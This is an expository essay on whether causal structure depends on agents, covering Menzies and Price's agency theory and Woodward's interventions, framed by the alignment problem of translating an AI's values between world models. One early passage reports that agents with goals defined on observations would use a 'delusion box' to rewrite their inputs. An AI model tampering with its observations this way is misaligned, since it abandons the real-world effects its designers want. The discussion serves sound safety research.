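# Does causal structure depend on the observer? Agency theories of causation and the translation of values between world models

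## Translating values between world models, and why causal structure is proposed as common ground

A system's causal structure is the pattern of dependence that determines what would happen if something changed one part of it. A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so pushing the needle down would not bring one. Most people take such facts to belong to the world, as the masses and positions of things do. Some philosophers hold instead that they reflect the standpoint of beings who act, and others, following Bertrand Russell, that fundamental physics contains no causation. The dispute belongs mainly to metaphysics, but it also bears on how an artificial agent can keep its goals when it replaces its model of the world with a better one.

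### Goals stated in a model that turns out to be wrong

A world model is an agent's representation of how the world is arranged and how it changes. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that even a bare rule for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly. An ontology is the set of things and states that a world model represents. A chess program's ontology, for example, includes pieces and squares but not the wood a physical set is made of. A utility function assigns a number to each state or history according to how good the agent takes it to be.

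A utility function takes the states of some ontology as its inputs, so an agent that discards the ontology has nothing to apply the function to. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named this problem an ontological crisis and was the first to state it formally. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he imagines an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its old goal is now undefined, rather than false or unattainable, because the things it referred to are missing from the new model.

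De Blanc rejects defining utility over the agent's raw inputs. This would avoid the need for translation, since the inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about their source, but the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for those effects. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, illustrates the danger with an example from work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which the agent has access to a "delusion box" that rewrites its observations before they reach it. Several kinds of agent with goals defined on observations will choose to use the box, because it gives them perfect inputs with little effort. Hibbard would therefore define utility on a learned model of the environment. The designer has to write specifications in advance (a description of a person, some photographs) and hope that they match something in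 the model the agent eventually learns. If they match nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking.

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but a helper with a more accurate model of the world has no ghosts to make happy. Most human values seem safer. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that people value things such as other people and trees, which belong to high-level descriptions of the world. Such values can survive a revolution in physics, such as quantum mechanics, because nobody ever stated them in terms of particles. Demski and Garrabrant also want an account of what happens when the high-level descriptions themselves change, but they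 do not have one.

### De Blanc's method

Value translation means restating a utility function defined on one world model in terms of another. De Blanc attempts this for simple models, each with a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the agent emits a motor symbol, such as "left". The model then moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the motor symbol, and the agent receives a sensor symbol with probabilities that depend on the new state. A model therefore consists of one transition matrix T^x for each motor symbol x and a single matrix A that gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

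To translate a utility function U from an old ontology O₀ to a new ontology O₁, De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to the states of O₀. The agent can then evaluate a new state by finding the corresponding old state and using its utility, so the translated function is U∘φ. The map may also return a probability distribution over old states, in which case the utility of the new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

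What makes one map better than another? De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever labels their states happen to carry, and to come as close as possible to an isomorphism, meaning a one-to-one match that preserves all the structure. To measure closeness he adds a second map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and tests whether each model can simulate the other. Start from a state of the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model respond to action x, and translate the result back. The outcome should be near to what the new model gives for x directly:

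φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ ≈ T₁^x for every action x,

and likewise with the two models exchanged. The maps should also respect the senses, so that A₀φ is close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ is close to A₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, adds up the mismatches, and searches for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

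In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, a step into an end wall leaves it where it is, and its sensors register only "left end", "right end" or "neither". It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third (0.503 to 0.496). The translated utility is, as desired, 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old third square, the same map would have given 1 to the new fourth square and about a half to the middle one, which is sensible because the old third square has no exact counterpart.

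The corridor example also shows how much the translation depends on the agent's own actions. All the inner squares look alike to the sensors. The second differs from the fourth in how many steps left or right it takes to reach a wall, and that information is entirely in the transition matrices, one for each action. An agent that could only stand still would have no basis for matching the new second square with the old second rather than the old third. De Blanc treats the list of motor symbols as a fixed property of the agent's body and leaves to others the case of an agent that acquires new motors. His method therefore builds the agent's available actions into the translation.

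He also acknowledges that the criterion is ad hoc and that the search is impractical for large models. Another weakness matters more in the ghost example than in the corridor example. A search for the least bad map always returns some map, so the method would translate the ghost-lover's utilities into the new model without any sign that nothing there warranted them.

### Why agreement on predictions is not enough

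Two good models of the same world can give the same probabilities for everything an observer could record and still differ in what they posit behind the records, so matching them is not automatic. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, illustrate the problem with two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who agree on every observable probability but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Their remedy is the natural latent, a hidden variable that makes the observed parts independent of one another once its value is known, and whose value can be read off each part alone. They note that people and neural networks seem in practice to converge on many of the same concepts, but there has been no guarantee that they will.

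Guaranteeing that an agent's values carry over from one world model to another would require a canonical target, a structure that every adequate model of the same world shares and through which the values can be translated. All accurate models share the observable probabilities, but these are not enough, because an agent can satisfy a goal defined only on observations by using a delusion box to alter what it observes. The target has to include more than a model's predictions but less than its full inner workings, and causal structure is one candidate.

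### Causal models and the do-operator

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the set of equations underlying the graph. Exogenous variables have values set outside the model, while each endogenous variable is a function of its direct causes and of exogenous factors. A probability distribution over the exogenous variables completes the model. An intervention sets one variable directly and leaves the other causal relations unchanged. Pearl writes it as do(X=x) and carries it out by replacing the function for X with the constant x and keeping everything else the same.

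A small example shows what this adds. Let X be 1 on days when a neighbour visits a convalescent man, and let Y be 1 on days when the man is in good spirits. Otherwise each is 0. In the first model, the arrow runs from X to Y. A fair coin toss determines whether the neighbour visits, and the man is in good spirits only if the neighbour does, except that on one day in ten an unrelated disturbance reverses his mood. In the second model, the arrow runs from Y to X. The coin toss determines the man's mood, and the neighbour, who likes cheerful company, visits only if the man is in good spirits, again with an exception one day in ten. In both models, a visit and good spirits occur together on 45% of days, neither occurs on another 45%, and each occurs without the other on 5%, so no record of visits and moods, however long, could distinguish the two models.

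Now suppose someone sends the neighbour round regardless. In the first model, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9, because the man's mood still depends on the visit. In the second it is 0.5, because the intervention replaces the equation that made the visit depend on his mood, and his mood is still set by a coin toss. A third model fits the diary just as well. In it, fine weather brings the neighbour out and, nine times in ten, also determines the man's mood, with no arrow between X and Y in either direction.

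| Model | Chance of good spirits on days with a visit | Chance of good spirits if someone forces a visit | Chance of a visit if someone forces good spirits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit → spirits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spirits → visit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weather → both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns give part of the interventional structure of each model, meaning the facts about what would follow from each possible intervention.

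Observational data also fail to determine the causal model when variables can take more than two values. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) considers a linear relation with normally distributed noise. Whenever Y = αX + noise fits the data, X = βY + noise fits them equally well for a suitable β, yet the two equations generally disagree about the effects of interventions. The most general result, proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), is that for any structural causal model there is another with the same observational probabilities but different interventional ones. Extra assumptions can narrow the choice between such models.

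The gap can even make a treatment that is harmful on average look beneficial. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. If officials gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with natural resistance to the disease, so the treated group does well even though the drug lowers survival on average. An agent that values survival and carries over only the observed probabilities would treat everyone.

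### What causal structure would preserve

That agent's goal concerns an outcome, and it needs causal structure only to pursue the goal well. Other values seem to be partly about causal structure itself. Suppose the neighbour cares about helping the man, not only about his being cheerful. A day with a visit and good spirits has X=1 and Y=1 under either model. She has probably helped him if the arrow runs from visit to spirits, but if it runs the other way, she has visited someone who was already cheerful. Scoring days by their values of X and Y can't distinguish these cases, so a translation that matches states by what an observer would record loses the difference she cares about.

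Values besides helping involve causation. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that researchers have given formal causal definitions of harm, intent, deception and manipulation. A person who objects to being deceived, even when deception would leave everyone better off, holds such a value.

Preserving interventional structure is a minimum for values like helping, but it may not be enough. Whether the neighbour's visit made the difference on a particular Tuesday depends on what would have happened without it, given what did happen. In the first model as described, a visit followed by good spirits means that no disturbance occurred that day, so the man would certainly have been low without the visit. In a second model, he is cheerful regardless of visits on 10% of days, low regardless on another 10%, and cheerful only if visited on the remaining 80%.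 Every probability under intervention is the same as in the first model, but the chance that Tuesday's visit made the difference drops from 1 to 8/9.

The best evidence that every adequate model might share this structure is the main theorem of Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind. It concerns an agent that makes a decision with partial information about its environment and learns of interventions on the variables in that environment. An example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some new treatment. If the agent chooses optimally across a sufficiently wide range of interventions, one can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The proof varies the mixture of interventions to find the points at which the best decision switches, and those points determine the parameters of the causal model. For agents that fall slightly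 short of the optimum, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall. Two agents of very different design, each robust in this sense in the same environment, would therefore have to contain the same causal model of whatever is relevant to both their goals.

This strong result is the closest thing in the literature to a reason for treating causal structure as a canonical target, but it depends on several assumptions. Richens and Everitt begin with a given set of environment variables and a true causal network over them, and they require robustness to interventions on all of those variables. They also restrict the proof to tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the environment, a restriction they expect to be able to lift. Starting from a given set of variables is the serious limitation for value translation, because the variables themselves change in an ontological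 crisis. The theorem covers convergence on the arrows between agreed variables, but it does not determine which variables to agree on.

### Whose interventions?

De Blanc's matrices already contain some interventional information, since they specify what follows when the agent emits each motor symbol, but they may not contain all of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action do not always determine the causal relation between two variables X and Y. How much the agent's actions reveal about causal structure depends on which variables it can change separately.

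In the table above, an agent that can send visitors but cannot otherwise affect the man's mood will find no difference between the second and third models, because forcing a visit leaves his spirits at 0.5 in both. An agent that can cheer him up by other means but cannot influence the neighbour will be able to tell those two models apart, but not the first and third. In the statistical literature, *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) calls models interventionally equivalent when they agree on observations and interventions, and allows the equivalence to be relative to a restricted set of interventions, such as those available to each agent here.

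*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) makes the restriction explicit by specifying an "admissible family": which variables an experimenter may manipulate, how many at once, and which results the experimenter can observe. The procedure tests candidate models until the remaining ones agree on every admissible intervention up to a chosen cost. In one experiment, the researchers trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. On pictures in which the experimenters had changed a single digit, however, they disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time. Any certificate of agreement covers only the admissible family, and the formalism does not determine which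 family to use.

Pearl's definition of the do-operator permits an intervention on any endogenous variable in a model, whether or not anything could bring that intervention about. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an intervention as a change from outside the modelled system, and remark that in many settings this means a deliberate act by an agent outside it. James Woodward defines interventions without mentioning agents. If he is right, an agent's repertoire of possible interventions limits only what it can find out about a causal structure that exists independently of it. If causation instead consists in what an agent could use as a means to what, the repertoire may help determine the structure, and two agents with different powers need not share one. A translation meant to preserve what would follow from every possible intervention must therefore first specify whose interventions count.

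## The agency theory of Menzies and Price

*Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), by the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price, is the fullest statement of the agency theory of causation. On their account, A causes a separate event B exactly when a free agent could use A as an effective means of producing B. The title refers to an old distinction between two kinds of properties. Primary qualities, such as shape and mass, belong to an object whatever anyone perceives, while secondary qualities, such as colour, depend in some way on the responses of perceivers. Menzies and Price class causation as a secondary quality, with action playing the role that eyesight plays for colour.

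Others had linked causes with action before Menzies and Price. Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality* (1929) connected the asymmetry of cause and effect with the fact that people can know about the past without knowing their own present intentions. *Causal Interactionism* (Van Aken, 2018) recounts that in 1940 R. G. Collingwood dismissed as nonsense the idea of causes as powers at work in nature independently of people. Collingwood kept a practical sense of the word, useful in medicine and engineering, in which a cause gives people control over something, as vitamin C gives them control over scurvy. *The Causation Recipe* defends Douglas Gasking's view that people say A causes B where they could produce an event like A "as a means to producing one of the B sort". In 1971 G. H. von Wright wrote, in a passage that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an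 Agency Theory*, that to think of a relation as causal is to think of it "under the aspect of (possible) action". Menzies and Price added probability so that the theory could cover causes that make their effects more likely without guaranteeing them.

### Agent probability

*Taking Control* (Strandin 2020), a study of theories that explain causation by manipulation, gives two reasons why "A causes B" cannot simply mean that A makes B more probable, or P(B|A) > P(B). This relation is symmetrical, since whenever A raises the probability of B, B also raises the probability of A. It also holds between two effects of a common cause. Hans Reichenbach added the conditions that a cause must come before its effect and that no event earlier than the cause may account for their correlation. Nancy Cartwright objected that describing the earlier events correctly already requires causal notions. Price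 responded in a 1991 paper by starting from agency instead.

The agent probability of B given A, written P_A(B), is the probability that B would hold if an agent freely chose to realise A. To assess it, the agent imagines that A has a new history, which begins with the decision and replaces whatever would ordinarily have led to A.

The link with causation runs through choice. Take an agent who cares only about B, who assigns a utility of 1 to any outcome with B and 0 to any outcome without it, and for whom A has no cost of its own. The expected utility of doing A is P_A(B) × 1 + (1 − P_A(B)) × 0, which is just P_A(B). The expected utility of not doing A is likewise P_¬A(B). So A is worth doing exactly when

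P_A(B) > P_¬A(B).

The result is the same for any other utilities that rank B above its absence, because they only multiply the difference between the two probabilities by a positive number. When the inequality holds, Menzies and Price call A a means to B, and they identify causes with means. The same inequality holds for someone who dreads B, who takes it as a reason to avoid A. The theory therefore ties causation to the capacity to act, but not to what the agent wants.

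### The barometer

Suppose a barometer reads low on one day in three. A storm follows with probability 0.8 after a low reading and 0.2 otherwise, so the overall probability of a storm is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. A low reading doubles that probability, so on the simple account it would count as a cause of storms.

Now suppose an agent opens the barometer's case and sets the needle by hand, ignoring the weather. The reading now originates in the agent's decision and is no longer evidence about the air pressure. A storm has probability 0.4 whether the agent sets the needle low or high, so neither a person who wants storms nor one who fears them has any reason to touch it. The agent probabilities therefore show that the correlation was spurious, without any search for the common cause. James Woodward uses a similar barometer example to explain the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's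 *Causation and Manipulability*.

The same device gives causation a direction. Assume for simplicity that the barometer reads low exactly when the pressure is low. An agent who moves the needle leaves the probability of low pressure at 1/3, but one who lowers the pressure, by sealing the barometer in a chamber and pumping out the air, makes a low reading certain. Pressure is therefore a cause of the reading, but the reading is not a cause of the pressure, although the criterion does not refer to their order in time.

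This account depends on the rule that agents must not treat their own free choices as evidence of whatever might have led to them. In Strandin's example, seeing a stranger go into a doctor's surgery gives you some reason to think the stranger is ill, but deciding to stay away yourself gives you no reason to think you are well. The rule is less obvious in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory where a choice seems to be evidence about something it cannot affect. Price devoted most of his 1991 paper to defending his treatment of this problem.

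### Evidence and meaning

Menzies and Price then take up four standard objections to theories like theirs. For each, they look for a parallel objection to a familiar theory of colour, on which red things are exactly those that would look red to someone with ordinary eyesight in normal light. They argue that the replies that defend the colour theory also defend their theory of causation.

One objection is that the theory confuses the evidence for causal claims with their meaning. Experiments are the best way to find out about causes, but it does not follow that causal claims are about experiments. One could equally object that looking red is only the best evidence of being red. Menzies and Price reply that, on their view, colour consists partly in a relation to human responses, and that the evidence can still mislead. For example, a white wall looks red under a red lamp. Similarly, the results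 of a run of trials can differ by chance from the true agent probability, so a causal claim may be false even if every trial so far has supported it.

The analogy with colour answers the charge that Menzies and Price define causal claims by the method of checking them, but it gives no reason to think that causation is like colour. The best way to find out an object's mass is to weigh it, yet nobody concludes that mass depends on the people who weigh things. The analogy shows only that a theory of this kind can be coherent. Support for the theory has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from its success with examples like the barometer.

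Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, offers a different reply. He withdraws the theory from metaphysics and presents it as philosophical anthropology, an explanation of why creatures in the human situation come to speak and think in causal terms. Since the theory then makes no claim about what causation is, the objection that it conflates this with how people detect causation no longer applies. But the change makes the theory much less useful to anyone who wants to know whether all accurate models of the world share a causal structure, since an account of why people talk about causes could be correct whether or not they do. Strandin adds that Price treats every concept, including mass, in this anthropological way, and that the comparison with colour therefore tells us little about causation in particular.

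### Circularity

"Bringing about" is a causal expression, so a definition of causation that uses it appears circular. Von Wright had answered that the connection between an action and its result is logical rather than causal. For example, if the window stays shut, nobody has opened it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that human action must therefore be as basic a concept as causation.

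Menzies and Price again compare causation to colour. The definition of "red" contains the phrase "looks red", but a child can learn that phrase from samples, without a definition. Similarly, everyone has direct experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Menzies and Price look for the origin of the idea of causation in this experience of success, whereas David Hume looked for it in the experience of one thing following another.

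Woodward thought this put too much weight on experience, since much causal learning consists in acquiring skills and depends on inborn mechanisms. Price answers that he and Menzies meant "experience" as a school means it when it advertises for staff with teaching experience. The school wants people who have taught, not people who have only watched lessons. He now thinks that the first speakers of a causal language had to be agents but needed no concept of agency, though a theorist may describe what they did in causal terms. But he grants that "agency" is a poor answer to the question of what a world must contain for there to be causes in it, since that would be like saying that bricks have to be made from a special kind of brick.

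The reply works as an account of learning, but the word "free" causes a problem for it as an account of what causation is. Suppose the person setting the needle can see a pressure gauge and freely chooses to match it. A storm again has probability 0.8 after a low setting and 0.2 after a high one, so the free act is still correlated with the storm even though the needle doesn't affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers also requiring that the act be uncorrelated with other causes of the effect, but finds this still too weak, because an act can produce the effect by another route, as when a patient recovers through the placebo effect of receiving a pill.

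Price accepts the criticism and offers a parallel for it too. In a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, a man who works in a tie shop learns to correct his judgements of colour for the lighting. Similarly, people could begin by trusting their own actions as tests of what causes what, then learn when to discount them. But the parallel is imperfect, because one can describe daylight without mentioning colours, whereas the reason to discount the gauge-watcher's act is the causal fact that air pressure influences both his hand and the weather.

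Strandin goes further, arguing that the inference from the needle to the weather is justified because the needle's setting has no outside causes of the wrong sort, and that an agent is only one way to ensure this. If a purely random process moved the needle, storms would have probability 0.4 after either reading, and the same conclusion would follow without anyone acting. Menzies later accepted part of this. In a 2006 review of Woodward's book, he wrote that many of its criticisms of the 1993 paper were sound, and that it was better to give up the reduction and use an openly causal notion of intervention.

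### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but no agent can move continental plates. A similar puzzle arises for colour, since the inside of the sun has a colour although no observer could survive there to see it. Menzies and Price reject the idea of solving these puzzles by imagining an ideal observer or agent, free from human limits, because some things would change if anyone looked. A pigment, for example, may alter as soon as light falls on it and still have had its own colour in the dark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason for doubt. The very early universe was too hot for atoms to exist, and it is unclear what situation we should imagine when we suppose that somebody acted there.

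Menzies and Price appeal instead to resemblance. They say that when an agent can use one event as a means to another, this is true in virtue of certain intrinsic features of the situation, which are "essentially non-causal". Two events that nobody can manipulate are cause and effect if their situation has the same features or closely similar ones. Seismologists can produce artificial earthquakes in their simulations by moving the simulated plates. If the simulation resembles the real fault in the essential respects, the friction under San Francisco caused the earthquake. Von Wright had dealt with the destruction of Pompeii similarly, by breaking the eruption of Vesuvius into smaller events of kinds that people can bring about, such as stones falling on heads and roofs giving way under a load.

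Woodward objects that the resemblance between a model and the natural process it represents is itself causal. Small models of natural processes often fail to scale up, because factors that are negligible in a laboratory become important over the length of a fault. A model may therefore look right without being right, since its accuracy depends on whether the same causal processes operate in it as in the earth. If so, Menzies and Price explain causation in unmanipulable cases by a resemblance that already presupposes causation.

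Price replies that Woodward faces the same problem. Woodward also believes that there are causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, and he needs a reason to think that they work as causes do here. If his reason is a similarity that he can describe without causal language, then such similarities exist after all. If it is a general principle, such as that moving a process does not change it, an agency theorist can use that principle too. Price accepts that people can make mistakes about which models scale.

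This reply shows that everyone has to extrapolate from nearby cases to distant ones, but not that everyone does so for the same purpose. As Strandin observes, Woodward holds that every cause is open to some possible intervention, human or otherwise, so for him resemblance is only evidence that a relation inside the sun is causal. Menzies and Price make resemblance part of the definition of causation. If the resemblance turned out to be causal itself, their reduction would fail, but Woodward's account would be unaffected.

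But if someone did describe the relevant features in non-causal terms, Daniel Hausman and Woodward have both pointed out, those features would seem to account for causation without agency. They would be present in the plates whether or not any agent existed, and agency would only have drawn people's attention to them. It is hard to see how the theory can extend causation to earthquakes in this way and still make agency part of what causation is.

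### Would other agents find other causes?

If causation depends on agents, there would apparently be no causes in a world without them, and different causes in a world with different agents. The colour theory seems to imply, just as absurdly, that sunsets had no colour before there were eyes. The usual remedy is to rigidify the definition by tying it to observers as they actually are. A sunset in an eyeless world is then red because it would look red to actual humans. One could rigidify "cause" in the same way, by tying it to the powers of actual agents.

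David Lewis, writing about a similar theory of value, remarked that rigidifying seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it. If human eyes had evolved differently, people would have rigidified on those eyes, sorted objects into other colours, and been equally justified in doing so. Menzies and Price concede the point and accept that causation is to some degree relative to agents.

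Menzies and Price argue that causal relations depend very little on an agent's particular capacities. A giant who could shove continents would count friction between plates as a cause of earthquakes because shoving them would be a means of producing one. Human beings can't do this, but they reach the same conclusion because the situation resembles ones they can manipulate. A creature too weak to lift a stone could reason about falling stones in the same way. Agents with different capacities would thus still "envisage the same range of possible causal relations". The only exceptions would be beings like the philosopher Michael Dummett's intelligent trees, which observe and think but cannot act. If Menzies and Price are right, any two agents could arrive at the same causal relations, however different their bodies, so their theory gives little reason to doubt that causal structure can serve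 as common ground between world models.

But the argument depends entirely on resemblance. In the example of the neighbour and the convalescent man, an agent that could only send visitors was unable to tell whether the man's good spirits brought visits or fine weather brought both. To learn what an agent that can cheer people directly could learn, it would need to have met a comparable situation in which it could change a mood, and it may never have done so. It would also have to be fairly sophisticated. Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent: those that grasp only what follows from their own manipulations, those that also recognise the same relation when others act, and those that also recognise it in nature where nobody acts. Price welcomes the distinction as an advance on the 1993 paper. De Blanc's agent in its corridor is of the first, purely egocentric kind. Its model records only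 what follows each of its own motor symbols, and nothing in that model would prompt it to extrapolate.

Price has since said that he and Menzies were wrong to think that no other causal viewpoints were possible. His most striking example is a race of agents for whom time runs the other way. He takes a more everyday example from Woodward. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had arrived with the drug. People do not regard the stranger's visit as a serious possibility, and which possibilities they take seriously depends partly on their interests. Price regards this variation between speakers as a small difference in causal viewpoint.

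Strandin doubts that this is a difference about causes in the relevant sense. A farmer blames a failed harvest on the lack of rain, not on the failure of hydrogen and oxygen in the air to combine into water over the field. Someone who did cite that failure would have odd expectations about what was likely to happen, but could still agree with the farmer about the physics. Similarly, in the antibiotics example, two people who disagree about whether the stranger's absence was "a cause" of the death can agree completely about what would have happened if someone had sent the stranger to the bedside.

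### Single events

Claims about a particular death or harvest raise another problem for the agency theory. Suppose Suzy throws a stone at a bottle and the bottle breaks. A bystander will say that her throw caused the breakage. But nobody can now bring about or prevent that throw, so there is no open choice to which an agent probability could apply. The obvious repair is to refer to kinds of event and say that throws of this kind are a means of breaking bottles.

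The repair fails if Billy also throws. His aim is as good as Suzy's, but her stone arrives first and his flies through the falling glass. Both throws are of the kind that breaks bottles, but only hers broke this one. Assessing the probabilities before either of them threw does not distinguish the throws. If each throw alone would break the bottle nine times in ten, independently of the other, then adding either throw to the other raises the probability of breakage from 0.9 to 0.99. Counting only throws that cause a stone to hit the bottle would distinguish them, but it would also put a causal verb into the definition.

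A cause can lower the probability of its effect. For example, a squirrel might kick a golf ball off course as it rolls towards the hole, and the slope might happen to turn the ball back so that it drops in. We would say that the kick caused the hole-in-one, but a golfer who wanted a hole-in-one would not choose such a kick as a means of getting it.

Philosophers first devised cases like this as objections to theories of what causation is. The cases also count against the position Price retreated to, an account of how people use causal language, because competent speakers say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, and a rule based on agent probabilities gives them no ground for the distinction. Any theory that equates causing something with making it more probable has this difficulty, whether or not it mentions agents. Still, the cases show that agent probabilities omit something people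 care about. Someone may want to have been the one who helped, like the neighbour wondering about her visit on a particular Tuesday, and even a complete list of agent probabilities may be too coarse to express that value.

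## Woodward's definition of intervention without agents

James Woodward keeps the idea that causes are means of changing their effects, but he drops the free agent from the definition. He defines an intervention as a change with a particular causal history, which a person, a coin toss or a gust of wind could produce. He leaves out the agent because a free act can be a poor test of what causes what.

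### The placebo case

Suppose that 60% of patients with some illness recover when a doctor openly gives them a pill containing a drug, and 30% recover when she gives them nothing. If someone dissolves the same drug in their soup without telling them, 30% recover, the same as when the soup contains no drug. The doctor gives the pill freely, so the agent probability of recovery is 0.6 if the patient swallows the drug and 0.3 if not. By Menzies and Price's criterion, swallowing the drug causes recovery. In fact the drug has no effect, and more patients recover with the pill because they expect to.

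The doctor makes no practical mistake by handing out pills, because openly giving a pill is an effective way to help her patients recover. She would be wrong only if she credited the drug. An agency theorist might reply that the soup case shows the drug doesn't work, since anyone who tried to cure people by putting it in their soup would fail. But we should rely on the soup case rather than the open pill because handing over a pill also affects recovery through the patient's expectations. That is a causal reason, as was the reason for discounting the gauge-watcher's act.

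Price treats the verdict on the pill as open to correction, like the tie seller's judgements of colour, and finds support in Woodward's own work on the psychology of causation. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward suggests that people by default treat their voluntary acts as well-designed experiments. Someone in an unfamiliar house who flips a switch and sees a lamp go on and off will usually be right to conclude that the switch controls the lamp. The default fails when a researcher running a drug trial unknowingly gives the drug to the healthier patients.

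On this revised view, the doctor first credits the drug and then changes her mind when she hears about the soup, so Price and Woodward reach the same conclusion. Price thinks any remaining disagreement is about the order of explanation, namely whether the idea of an intervention comes from people's corrections to their experience of acting or is more objective than anything such corrections could produce. The placebo case refutes the simple agency theory as a definition of causation, but it does not settle that disagreement.

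### The four conditions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward defines an intervention variable I for a variable X with respect to a second variable Y. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, set out his four conditions:

1. I causes X, or I → X.
2. For certain values of I, X depends on I alone. If other variables A and B normally help to determine X, so that X = f(I, A, B), then at those values X = g(I).
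3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. The path I → X → Y is allowed, but I → E → Y is not.
4. I is statistically independent of any variable Z that causes Y by a path that avoids X, so P(Z | I) = P(Z).

An intervention takes place when I has one of the values described in the second condition and thereby fixes the value of X.

Let X be whether a patient takes the drug and Y whether the patient recovers. The doctor who openly gives a pill violates the third condition, with the patient's expectation as E. The man who set a barometer's needle to match a pressure gauge violates the fourth, because his choice varies with the air pressure, which causes storms by a path that does not go through the needle. The researcher who favours healthier patients also violates the fourth condition.

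A coin toss can satisfy all four conditions if the staff follow it, the patients can't get the drug elsewhere, and everyone receives identical-looking pills, half of them dummies, so that the toss doesn't affect what patients expect. In the example, 60% would recover in each group, so the drug makes no difference. It also makes no difference in the soup case, where 30% would recover in each group. According to Baumgartner and Drouet, the second condition matters least, because researchers can learn a good deal from "soft" interventions, which influence X without fully controlling it.

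The conditions refer to causes, paths and probabilities, but not to people, choices or purposes. A process that involves no living thing can therefore be an intervention, and scientists call some of these processes natural experiments. When a human act is an intervention, it is one because of its causal characteristics, not because it is free or human.

### Causes defined by interventions

X is a total cause of Y if some possible intervention on X alone would change Y or its probability. This test misses some causes. Woodward gives the example of birth control pills, which raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two influences cancelled exactly, no intervention on the pills alone would change the risk, and comparing the agent probabilities of thrombosis for taking and not taking the pill would show no difference.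 Woodward therefore calls X a direct cause of Y if intervening on X would change Y or its probability while other interventions hold all the other variables in the model fixed. With pregnancy held fixed, taking the pill does change the risk.

Combined interventions can also distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. If we hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, whether the bottle breaks depends on whether Suzy throws. If we instead hold fixed that Suzy's stone did hit it, Billy's throw makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this method to a pair of gunmen, and notes that geneticists use a similar one when they suspect that one gene is a backup for another. They keep the backup inactive, then vary the main gene and look for a change in the organism. The method does not resolve every puzzle about single events, but it captures some of what agent probabilities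 left out, including part of what the neighbour wants to know about her visit on Tuesday.

"Possible" has a weak sense in these definitions. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physical way to change the moon's pull without changing anything else. A massive body brought in to move the moon would also pull on the sea, which would violate the third condition. Woodward replies that it is enough that Newtonian theory determines how the tides would behave if only the moon's pull were different. He counts an intervention as possible so long as "we" have well-grounded theories that give a reliable answer about what would happen. Taken literally, this means that whether the moon causes the tides depends on the state of physics, but the moon caused tides before Newton published his theory. The requirement works better as a test of whether someone is entitled to a causal claim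 than as part of what makes the claim true.

### Why the circle is not vicious

All four conditions use causal terms, so they cannot reduce causation to something else. Woodward accepts this because reduction was never his aim. The circularity would be vicious only if one had to know whether X causes Y to tell whether I is an intervention on X. Applying the conditions requires information about what causes X and about other causal routes to Y, but not about whether X causes Y. An investigator can know that a coin toss decides who gets the drug, and that the toss does not itself affect recovery, without knowing whether the drug works. If this were impossible, it would be hard to explain how people learn from experiments.

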